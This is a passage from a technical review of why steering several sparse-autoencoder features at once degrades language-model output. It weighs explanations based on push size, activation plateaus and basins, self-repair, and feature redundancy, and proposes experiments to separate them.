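| Tones, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.21 (90.8) | 5.62 (84.5) | 5.59 (84.2) |
| Tones, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 (90.2) | 5.74 (86.8) | 5.65 (87.8) |
| Traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.92 (93.2) | 2.33 (86.3) | 3.75 (90.1) |
| Traits, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.79 (93.7) | 1.84 (86.2) | 3.18 (88.9) |
| Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.86 (93.0) | 2.21 (89.3) | 3.83 (88.4) |

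ORBIT had a clear advantage on the traits but little or none on the tones. If its main benefit came from removing overlap, the opposite would be more likely, since the trait directions mostly overlap less than the tone directions. Ghasemi and colleagues think ORBIT has the advantage because it can intervene gently at every layer, while plain addition has to be limited to a few layers to keep the text coherent.

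Rotation alone kept the text coherent but hardly moved the traits. When the researchers applied separate rotations for empathy and flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, coherence stayed above 90, but the flattery score remained at about 2, the same as without steering. Another experiment varied the size of the boost for pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Size of the boost | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
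| 0 | 2.43 | 86.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.99 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 30.5 |

The trait directions and their overlap are the same in every row, so the collapse in coherence comes from the larger boost. Raising the boost from 2 to 4 lowers coherence by another 26 points without strengthening the traits. But the experiment doesn't compare pairs with single traits, so it can't show how much of the damage from joint steering is due to vector length.

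Off-target damage was small at the strengths the researchers chose. With up to three attributes, accuracy on six short benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics mostly stayed within 3 points of the unsteered models. This is encouraging for joint steering, but ORBIT differs from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's method in more than its use of rotation. It steers only at the newest token at each step, and it rotates the normalised vectors that the attention and feed-forward layers read, instead of the residual stream. The layers then add their altered outputs to the stream, so the stream's length can still change.

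## Explanations from the size and unfamiliarity of the combined push

Near-orthogonal directions hardly overlap, so correcting for overlap can do little, and the damage they do together needs another explanation. The combined push may be too large, or it may put the model into internal states unlike any that its training data produced. In either case, the damage doesn't require the three features to have any particular function, and any other push that is equally large or equally unfamiliar should do about as much harm.

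### How a longer stream weakens its original content

Before a later layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by its length. If a push p makes the stream r times as long, the layer reads a multiple of

(h + p) / (r·‖h‖)

so the original content h arrives at 1/r of its usual strength. The table applies this to the average norm ratios that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured. The percentages are approximate, because r varies from token to token.

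| Push | Norm ratio | Strength of the original content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, F-phil alone at −500 | 1.17 | 85% |
| Qwen, joint set at −500 | 1.50 | 67% |
| Qwen, random directions at −1000 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Qwen, joint set at −1000 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Gemma, joint set at +200 | 1.29 | 77% |
| Gemma, random directions at ±345 | 1.24 | 80% |
| Llama, joint set at −10 | 1.69 | 59% |
| Llama, random directions at ±17.9 | 1.74 | 58% |

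A drop in the recipe content from 85% to 67% of its original strength could matter if a later step needs that content to be above some threshold. If each of the three Qwen features weakens the original content as much as F-phil does, by about 15%, the separate losses add up to 44%, while the joint loss is 33%. Normalisation by itself therefore makes the joint loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses, and it can produce a sudden collapse only if a later step has such a threshold.

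The formula for the strength contains r but not the direction of the push, so random pushes that lengthen the stream equally should weaken a recipe equally and, if weakening is the cause, do equal harm. The harm was not equal, most clearly in Llama. Random pushes there weakened the original content slightly more than joint suppression did, yet the control outputs kept 90% of their normal diversity under negative random pushes and only 30% under joint suppression. Normalisation could still explain part of Qwen's general loss of quality, but not the placeholder codes.

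### Coefficients and natural activations

F-phil's average activation naturally differs by 11.87 between introspective and practical answers. A coefficient of 500 is about 42 times that gap, and 1,000 is about 84 times.

These ratios are rough. An activation of 12 contributes a vector of length 12 only if the feature's SAE decoder vector has length one, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not report decoder lengths. They also average activations over all the tokens of an answer. A feature that is active on a tenth of the tokens is ten times as strong on those tokens as its average, so its peak could be far above 12, but they do not report peaks.

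The length of the stream gives a rough idea of how large these corrections could be. It averages about 840 over generated text, so a natural contribution of 500 would be about 60% as long as the whole stream, which is unlikely for one feature when at least 50 are active at each token. The uncertainty matters less for suppression, because a contribution far below zero is outside the feature's natural range whatever the decoder length.

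The stream's linear reading along F-phil's direction can be negative in ordinary text, because other features overlap with it. If a stream of length 840 were spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, a typical reading along any one direction would be about 19 in size. Real activity varies much more along some directions than others, so the best basis for comparison would be the measured spread of readings on ordinary recipes, along each of the three directions and along their sum.

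Even with generous corrections, steering with one feature at −500 goes well beyond what the model produces by itself, yet the recipe usually stays intact, so leaving the natural range is not enough to break the text. An explanation based on unfamiliar states also needs to include how far the model can be pushed before it fails, and in which directions.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* measured unfamiliarity differently. It grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and found the directions in which the activity varied within each group. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the span of those directions. This is weak evidence that steering moves the activity in unfamiliar directions, because no group had more than eleven prompts, so each span had at most ten dimensions. In a stream of 768 dimensions, a typical random direction has more than 99%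 of its length outside a given ten-dimensional span.

The researchers caution that a small observed span doesn't mean the full range of natural activity is small. The result supports their argument that the observed prompts can't determine how the model responds to steering. But it can't show why steering with three features is worse than steering with one, since even a single steering direction lies almost entirely outside the span.

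### Plateaus around ordinary activity

Perturbation studies directly measure how far a model's activations can be moved before its output changes much. Many build on a GPT-2 experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel, who moved the activations at an early layer step by step in some direction and recorded how much the activations near the end of the model changed. The later activations changed little at first, then sharply. The initial flat stretch is called an activation plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around activations the model had produced from text, but not around random points with the same overall statistics.

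Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used this setup to test whether any collection of SAE features behaves like real activity. They built artificial activations in two main ways. The simpler method replaced every active feature with another that is active about as often, and gave it the same activation. The structured method also matched each feature's cosine with the strongest feature. They then moved real activity towards each kind of artificial activation and recorded the distance at which activity later in the model changed fastest.

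| Target of the push | Average distance to the sharpest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Artificial, with matched cosines | 21.7 |
| Artificial, without matched cosines | 24.8 |
| Random point with the same statistics | 26.2 |

GPT-2 responded to the structured combinations almost as early as to real activity. Part of their advantage over the simpler combinations arose because the simpler targets lay further from the starting point. The gap narrowed when the researchers set the step size relative to that distance.

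A second test started from the artificial activations and pushed towards random points. Of the four kinds of activation tested, real ones were the least sensitive to small pushes, and artificial ones without matched cosines were the most sensitive. Matching the cosines reduced the difference from real activations but did not remove it. A combination of genuine features at ordinary strengths can therefore be less stable than real activity when the features do not fit together. This is the best evidence here that the combination itself matters, apart from its size. However, the test used one small model and a single token position, and it measured changes in internal activity, so it doesn't show that such combinations ruin the text a model writes.

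Later work found the same pattern in other models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reported that stable regions emerge during training and become more sharply defined in larger models. *Activation plateaus* describes a similar switch when activations move gradually from those of one input to those of another. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an injected vector through later layers and found that its component along the original direction decayed exponentially, while the residual stream turned back towards its undisturbed path.

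Such recovery could explain why a model withstands one strong push, and a large enough joint push might exceed what the remaining layers can correct. In Qwen3-1.7B, only the last few of the 28 layers come after the steered one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also add the vector at every token, so those later layers can't draw on undisturbed activity from earlier in the text.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, separated the effect of direction from that of size by rotating activations without changing their length. They tested Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each natural activation lay in its own basin, a range of directions that the next few layers compress. A barrier, a range of directions in which a small rotation greatly changes the output, separated the basins of different natural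 activations. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones mostly shared one basin, without a barrier between them.

When the researchers rotated natural activity towards a random direction, the response was strongest after a turn of about 90 degrees. A push perpendicular to the stream turns it by less than 90 degrees, however long the push, and the matched random pushes in Qwen3-1.7B turned it by about 50. If the smaller model has similar basins, most random pushes would stop short of the barrier, which could explain why they do so little specific damage. Joint suppression also turns the stream by 50 degrees, but barriers may lie closer along learned directions, since GPT-2 responded after smaller turns when the targets were real.

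Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering works by moving the activity into a neighbouring basin and fails when it stops short or goes too far. They tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese. The model's top-ranked token was Chinese 68.1% of the time with a tuned fixed strength, 69.1% when they adjusted the strength at each token to land at the bottom of the next basin, and 79.1% when they chose the best strength for each token with hindsight. On text from other sources, the figures were 74.8%, 77.9% and 82.4%. Aiming at the basin gave statistically significant but small gains, so overshooting is probably only one reason steering fails.

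### Is a mixture worse at equal size?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran the closest test of whether combining directions makes a push of a given length more disruptive. After making each pair of directions exactly perpendicular, they rotated the activity towards one direction, towards the other, and towards mixtures of the two, and measured the angle at which the later activity had changed by a set amount.

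They describe the results with an exponent p. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of push that leave the plateau along each direction alone. A mixed push with components c₁ and c₂ leaves it when

(c₁/s₁)ᵖ + (c₂/s₂)ᵖ = 1

When each direction is measured in units of its own breaking point, a p of 2 means that only the overall length of the combined push matters. If p is larger, a mixture has to be longer than a push along one direction to reach the breaking point. If p were infinite, the pair would do nothing until one direction crossed its own threshold.

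The average exponent was 2.28 for frequently active SAE features in Gemma-2-9B and 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts. Further tests in five other models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also gave exponents above 2. Random directions gave 2.03. Mixtures of features are thus slightly less disruptive than single features of equal length, contrary to a simple "combinations are worse" account.

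The difference is small, though, and the same formula shows why joint steering at equal coefficients still has a larger effect. The table assumes equally sensitive directions and extends the formula to three features, a case the researchers did not test.

| Exponent p | Extra length that an equal mixture of two needs | Coefficient at which two together leave the plateau | Coefficient at which three together leave it |
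|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 71% of the single-feature coefficient | 58% |
| 2.28 | 4% | 74% | 62% |
| Infinite | 41% | 100% | 100% |

With an exponent of 2.28, three features leave the plateau when each has 62% of the coefficient it would need alone. This is enough to reproduce the order in which Qwen's control tasks failed at −500. For example, if a single feature breaks the engine explanation at a coefficient of 600 and the recipe at 750, one feature at 500 would break neither. Two features at 500 each would break the same tasks as a single feature at 678, so the engine explanation would fail but the recipe would not. Three would break the same tasks as a single feature at 809, so both would fail.

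I chose the values 600 and 750 to fit, so the agreement is weak evidence for this account.

It does show that features that are safe alone could be harmful together if damage starts once the push exceeds a certain size, even though a combined push is no more disruptive than a single-feature push of the same size.

This account predicts that a joint push should have slightly less effect than a single-feature push of the same length, but the equal-size comparisons of Qwen's placeholder text and Llama's diversity under amplification suggest the opposite. F-phil may be less sensitive than the other two features in its set, which would remove the conflict for Qwen. Also, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how much later activity changed, and equal changes in activity need not do equal harm to a recipe.

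### What a strong push writes

Gangloff (2026) shows that the kind of breakdown can depend on the direction even when steering uses only one. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, he built a vector for each of many mathematical concepts, such as "ring" or "group", from the average activity on texts about it. He steered two Qwen-based reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, at every token.

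Steering moved the models' internal measure of a concept in the intended direction only within a narrow range of strengths. In the larger model, this range was about 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of the activity. At 0.85 the text had deteriorated badly, and from 1.3 the measure no longer followed the steering. Subtracting a concept at that strength even raised its measure, along with those of many other concepts. The joint push in Qwen3-1.7B is about 1.15 times as long as the stream, so some breakdown is unsurprising, judging by these results. However, the models and layers differ, so the range may not be exactly the same.

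When Gangloff built the vectors by subtracting generic mathematical text, 94% of the words in the output from steering at 1.3 were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then". Random directions of the same size also broke the text, but without the connectives. One produced fragments such as "reciprocal [rec] in reciprocal [blue]".

The likely source is a component that these concept vectors share. Gangloff used the average effect of small changes at one layer on the model's final state to estimate which words this component makes more likely, and again found connectives. Subtracting the average of all the concept vectors from each one removes the component.

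Qwen's placeholder codes could have a similar origin. The sum of the three suppressed directions may push the model toward capital letters and invented names, so the codes could arise without any interaction between the features. Applying Gangloff's word estimate to the negative sum, and to each direction separately, would be a first test that takes little compute. It could miss an effect that appears only at full strength, because the estimate relies on small changes and smaller interventions tend to be more additive.

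### How an unusual combination could matter

Size can explain why joint steering crosses a threshold that single features do not reach at the same coefficient, and why even random pushes make Qwen's writing worse. It can't explain why pushes of the same length do such different damage. General unfamiliarity can't explain this either, because a random push is also unlike anything in ordinary text, yet it does little damage to Llama's writing. The damage seems to depend on whether the push is unfamiliar in directions that the later layers respond to.

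A small example shows how a combination could be harmful even at equal size. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes

ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

where a and b are the strengths of two perpendicular features. In ordinary text each is either 0 or 1, and they never occur together. The unit is therefore always inactive, and training never adjusts what it writes into the stream. Setting both features to 1 activates it for the first time, and it may write anything. A push of the same length along a alone reaches only 1.41, which leaves the unit inactive. The combination does something that neither feature does, although the directions are orthogonal and the lengths are equal.

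No experiment has shown that such units cause the broken recipes. The three Qwen features are also an awkward test case, because all three are more active on introspective answers and may often occur together. Amplifying them together would then exaggerate a familiar combination, while suppressing them together creates one that does not occur naturally. This fits Qwen's results, in which amplification spreads recognisable philosophical language and suppression produces invented codes. However, the sign of the push alone could explain the difference.

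A direct test would compare sets of three features that often occur together in text with sets of three that never do, adding the features at their natural strengths and keeping the total length equal across sets. If unfamiliar combinations are the cause, the features that never occur together should damage recipes more, even though no coefficient is extreme.

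## Explanations from what the features do

Pushes of the same length can do different damage, so part of the explanation must lie in what the steered directions do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think that their three features can substitute for one another, and that a recipe fails only when steering suppresses all of them. At least two other explanations are possible. Perpendicular features may have nearly the same effect on the output, so that steering them together strengthens that effect. Or the features may be parts of a single concept that occupies several dimensions.

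### The substitution account

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the three Qwen features as individually substitutable but jointly necessary. Their argument has three steps:

1. Each feature is a "content-bearing direction", which helps the model fill fluent sentences with meaning.
2. When steering suppresses one feature, the model takes its content from the other two.
3. When steering suppresses all three, the model can still produce the form of a recipe but has nothing meaningful to put in it.

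The evidence for the first step is that the features can change what a text is about. Amplifying F-disc gives even a recipe a contemplative tone, and the researchers take this effect on unrelated topics as a sign that the direction carries content. But it shows only that the feature can add content when amplified, not that the model normally uses the feature to write recipes.

The researchers infer the second step because recipes stay readable when one feature is suppressed. But the recipes would also stay readable if the model needed none of the three features. The researchers don't measure whether the model relies more on F-disc and F-wonder once F-phil is suppressed.

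The design also limits where substitution could happen. The researchers add the vector to the output of layer 20, so for a given text, steering changes nothing before that point. The natural activations of F-disc and F-wonder at layer 20 therefore can't rise in response to suppressing F-phil unless the model first writes different words. Any other substitution has to happen in the later layers, which would need to make more use of the two remaining features.

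The third step fits Qwen's recipes and tyre instructions, but not the engine explanation. That explanation fails when any two features are suppressed at −500, or any one at −1000, even though at least one feature is still available. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe recipes and tyre instructions as tasks with a low demand for grounding, so an engine explanation may need more sources of content. Testing this would require a measure of that demand that doesn't depend on which tasks fail.

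### What suppression removes from a recipe

A more basic problem for the account is that the selection method favours features that are weak on practical answers. Of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, 22 had an average activation of at least 5 on introspective answers with the typical vocabulary and below 1 on practical answers. Suppressing an inactive feature can't remove any of a recipe's content.

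One possible reply is that a feature with a low average activation can still be strongly active in short bursts. A feature that reaches 20 on five tokens of a 200-token recipe and is inactive on the rest averages only 0.5, but those five tokens could be the ones where the model chooses an ingredient. Another reply is that later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE's activations, so they may use a small component along the feature's direction even where its SAE activation is zero.

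Even if the recipe uses these directions, subtracting a fixed vector doesn't erase the information along them. If the readings along F-phil are 3 at one token and 8 at another, suppression at −500 changes them to −497 and −492, which still differ by 5. The later layers lose this difference only if they respond the same way to all strongly negative readings, as a ReLU does, or if normalisation shrinks it too much. Both are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

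The control with unrelated triples is also evidence against the account. Those features were active on practical answers, so they are more likely to encode the content of a recipe, yet suppressing them produced no detectable codes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could reply that these features encode something else, such as grammar or layout, which would fit the higher rate of loops and very short outputs.

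It is also unclear why three features should matter so much in such a large dictionary. Suppressing the philosophy features should still leave the model with features for tomatoes, onions and simmering. The account could still hold if all content passes through a later step that depends on these three features. But then the model would rely on them for every recipe, even though they were chosen because they activate weakly on recipes.

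### Damage from amplification

In Gemma, the clearest damage comes from amplifying the features, which removes none of them. To explain this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose that pushing content-bearing directions above or below their normal range makes the model fall back on a default. This default is invented codes in Qwen and words such as "human" and "AI" in Gemma.

This makes the account compatible with both signs, but the model's loss of all its substitutes no longer explains why the recipe fails. One could reply that a very strong feature drowns out the others, so amplification also deprives the model of content. In that case, the features need not be substitutes for one another, because anything that drowns out the recipe would have the same effect.

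The account also doesn't predict which sign will do the damage. Before testing Llama, the researchers expected amplification to do the damage, based on how often the unsteered model already used its typical vocabulary. They also expected the text to keep its normal diversity, but joint steering did damage with both signs and sharply reduced diversity. Their rule has predicted the sign correctly in one of three models.

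Gemma's supposed default also closely resembles the subject of the amplified features, which all concern disclaimers and comparisons with humans. The steered soup recipe continues with phrases such as "human-made human-created human-process". The simpler explanation is that amplifying these features produced those phrases. Amplifying three unrelated Gemma features would help distinguish the two explanations, because a true default should appear whichever features cause the breakdown.

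### Compensation inside language models

In self-repair, later parts of a model change in a way that partly makes up for the removal of an earlier part. Research on this effect makes substitution more plausible in general.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one attention layer at a time, by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the score of the model's top word. When they removed a middle layer, changes in the later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top word's score and now lowered it less.

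Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024). Self-repair was common but incomplete, varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes raised the score of the right word above its original level. They attribute up to about 30% of the repair to normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining content becomes stronger. Strong steering lengthens the stream and has the opposite effect, so this kind of repair can't explain why a recipe survives strong steering.

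Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier parts of the model. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3, which looks like repair even though no other part has taken over the head's work.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers changed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the answer. They describe each contribution with a straight line:

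E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal has its natural value and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. The constants "own" and γ are fitted to each direction. If γ is negative, the direction supports the right answer more as the original signal weakens, as a backup would. However, a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise, and most of the responses were close to straight lines. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition was already there and that removing the signal only releases it.

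The closest parallel to the substitution account is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2-small, where eight backup heads largely make up for the loss of the three main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* identifies backup heads by measuring which heads have a larger effect after the main ones are removed, and it recovers most of the known backups. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the method ranked the known backups no better than chance. Freezing the heads it had found at their normal output, so that they could not compensate, sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name.

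So parts of a language model can be dispensable individually but matter a great deal together. Researchers disagree about how this happens, even in the GPT-2 circuit. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test there followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. They interpret this as evidence that these heads were already counteracting the main ones, rather than serving as inactive backups.

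None of these experiments removed SAE features, and McGrath and colleagues list self-repair among features as an open question. The experiments also stay much closer to the model's natural states than strong steering does. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses levelled off once they pushed the signal past its value for the opposite answer. Steering at −500 goes much further than that, so compensation that works for ordinary removals may not work at that strength.

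The method from *Conditional Co-Ablation* would test substitution directly. Researchers could keep a recipe's text fixed and measure how much removing F-disc changes the next-word prediction, with and without F-phil suppressed. If F-disc acts as a substitute, removing it should change the prediction more when F-phil is suppressed.

### Perpendicular directions with the same effect

Two perpendicular directions can have exactly the same effect. If a later layer reads the sum of two coordinates, a push along (1, 0) changes the result as much as a push along (0, 1). For small pushes along unit directions w₁ and w₂, the cosine between their effects on the output is

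cosine of effects = (Jw₁)·(Jw₂) / (‖Jw₁‖ ‖Jw₂‖)

where J is the matrix of the output's first derivatives with respect to the stream. This can have any value from −1 to 1 when w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular.

If three perpendicular features have the same effect and the effects add up, a joint push does about 1.7 times as much as a single-feature push of the same length. A shared effect could therefore explain why the joint push does more in the equal-length comparisons, without any interaction between the features.

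The post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, from a 2024 research training programme, gives an extreme example. Its author started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8, then repeatedly trained new vectors to reproduce its effect on the activity at layer 16, keeping each one perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The stream has 2,048 dimensions, and more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors made the model write code.

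The example proves that a shared effect is possible, but its vectors differ from SAE features. The author trained them to have the same effect, and they are much longer than the original vector. When the author shortened some of them to the original's length, the model refused the request as it normally would. This fits one of the author's suggestions, that the vectors exploit unnatural states.

The average of the first two vectors made the model write code only some of the time, and the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. If the vectors' effects added up, the average of 20 would still make the model write code, because it would combine 20 effects, each at a twentieth of its strength. The effects therefore do not add up at reduced strength, probably because each vector needs most of its length to work. The post doesn't test the sum at full strength, which would be the equivalent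 of joint steering.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* directly measures how SAE features affect the output. The researchers removed one active feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. They then calculated the cosines between the changes each feature caused in different contexts. If a feature always has the same kind of effect, these cosines should be close to 1.

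The researchers had enough data on 10,632 features associated with facts about cities and countries, from three SAEs, and only 25 of these had one consistent direction of effect. Of 239 features associated with operations such as copying a word from the prompt, three did. A feature that helps to copy words has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect changes with the context.

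Two features may therefore have similar effects on a recipe and different effects elsewhere. The study doesn't compare features with each other, so it can't show how often this happens. It also removes features at their natural strength, but strong amplification may have more uniform effects because it can force the same vocabulary into any text.

Gemma's recipes are the best evidence that features steered jointly share an effect. The three directions are almost exactly perpendicular, but the features have similar subjects and may well favour the same words. If so, adding all three could fill a recipe with "human" at a coefficient where one feature does not. Qwen's amplification results are also consistent with a shared effect, since F-disc and feature 22082 each spread philosophical language into unrelated tasks on their own.

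The explanation fits suppression in Qwen less well. If the three features had the same effect, suppressing F-phil alone at −1000 should produce about as many codes as suppressing either of the others alone by the same amount, and perhaps 60% of the joint effect. It produced almost none. F-disc or F-wonder might produce the codes alone, or the codes might appear only once a shared effect passes some threshold. Without results for those two features alone at −1000, neither possibility can be ruled out.

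### One concept in several dimensions

The three features could also be parts of one unit. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues showed that some concepts need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a plane. Each day fixes both coordinates, so the coordinates aren't separate concepts, and one alone isn't enough to identify a day. Interventions gave evidence that the model computes with the whole plane.

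An SAE cannot store a plane as a single dictionary entry, so it has to divide the plane among several. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. SAEs with more dictionary entries divided the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own feature. Michaud and colleagues worry that large SAEs may use much of their dictionary this way. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries learned only 3 million distinct features. They leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, and their SAEs did not divide some other artificial shapes as finely.

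Small cosines between the features can't rule out a shared subspace, because three perpendicular directions always span a three-dimensional space and could be its axes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say that the small cosines do rule out redundancy through a shared subspace, but they also say that their result is consistent with concepts that occupy subspaces.

The cosines make it unlikely that many features divide up a subspace of few dimensions. If 24 features divide a circle evenly, neighbouring directions are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues also expect cosines close to 1 when many features share a space of few dimensions. Nearly perpendicular features can only divide a subspace coarsely, with about one feature per dimension.

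A shared subspace also makes it hard to explain why the recipe survives when only one feature is suppressed. Suppose a concept's natural values lie on a circle of radius 12, and later layers read the position on the circle from its angle. A push of 500 along one axis moves every point to within 1.4 degrees of the same direction, so the angle barely distinguishes the points. Suppressing one feature should then be enough to destroy the concept. If the layers read each coordinate separately, the recipe could survive, but then there is little reason to treat the three features as one unit.

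There is also no evidence that Qwen uses such a concept when it writes recipes. The three features relate to philosophy and introspection, so losing a concept they share should harm a recipe no more than losing the individual features.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table gives predictions for a recipe prompt, based on the simplest version of each explanation. No study has yet run these tests on the three features.

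| Test | Substitution | Same effect | Shared subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the features to zero instead of subtracting a fixed vector | The recipe survives each removal but fails when all three are gone | Little damage, because the features are barely active | Removing the whole subspace does most damage, if recipes use it |
| Measure the cosine between the output effects of the separate pushes | Low, if the features carry independent content | Close to 1 | Can be low |
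| Suppress two features and amplify the third | The recipe survives, because one source of content remains | The effects partly cancel, so the damage is milder | The damage remains, because the activity still leaves its natural region |
| Compare the three readings on ordinary text | Each can vary without the others | No particular pattern | The readings vary together and trace a curve or surface |

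Setting the features to zero is the most important test of substitution. If the recipe stays intact with all three at zero, as seems likely, the damage must come from pushing their activations far below zero. To test for a shared subspace, researchers should also remove the residual stream's entire component in the span of the three directions, since the SAE's activations may not capture all of it.

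The output effects need to be compared on the same text and at the strength used for steering, because the formula with J holds only for small pushes. A cosine also ignores the size of the effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a measure that includes it, to compare matching features from two SAEs trained on an image model:

relative distance = Σ‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖² / Σ‖Δ₁‖²

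Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that the two interventions cause in the output, and the sums run over the test inputs. The distance is 0 for identical effects and 2 for perpendicular effects of equal size.

Gemma is the best model for testing a mix of amplified and suppressed features, because its feature directions are so close to perpendicular that reversing one changes the length of the combined steering vector by less than 1.5%. If the features have the same effect, amplifying two and suppressing the third at a coefficient of 200 should produce recipes with about as many "human" and "AI" words as amplifying one feature alone. If only the vector's length matters, the recipes should break as often as they do when all three are amplified.
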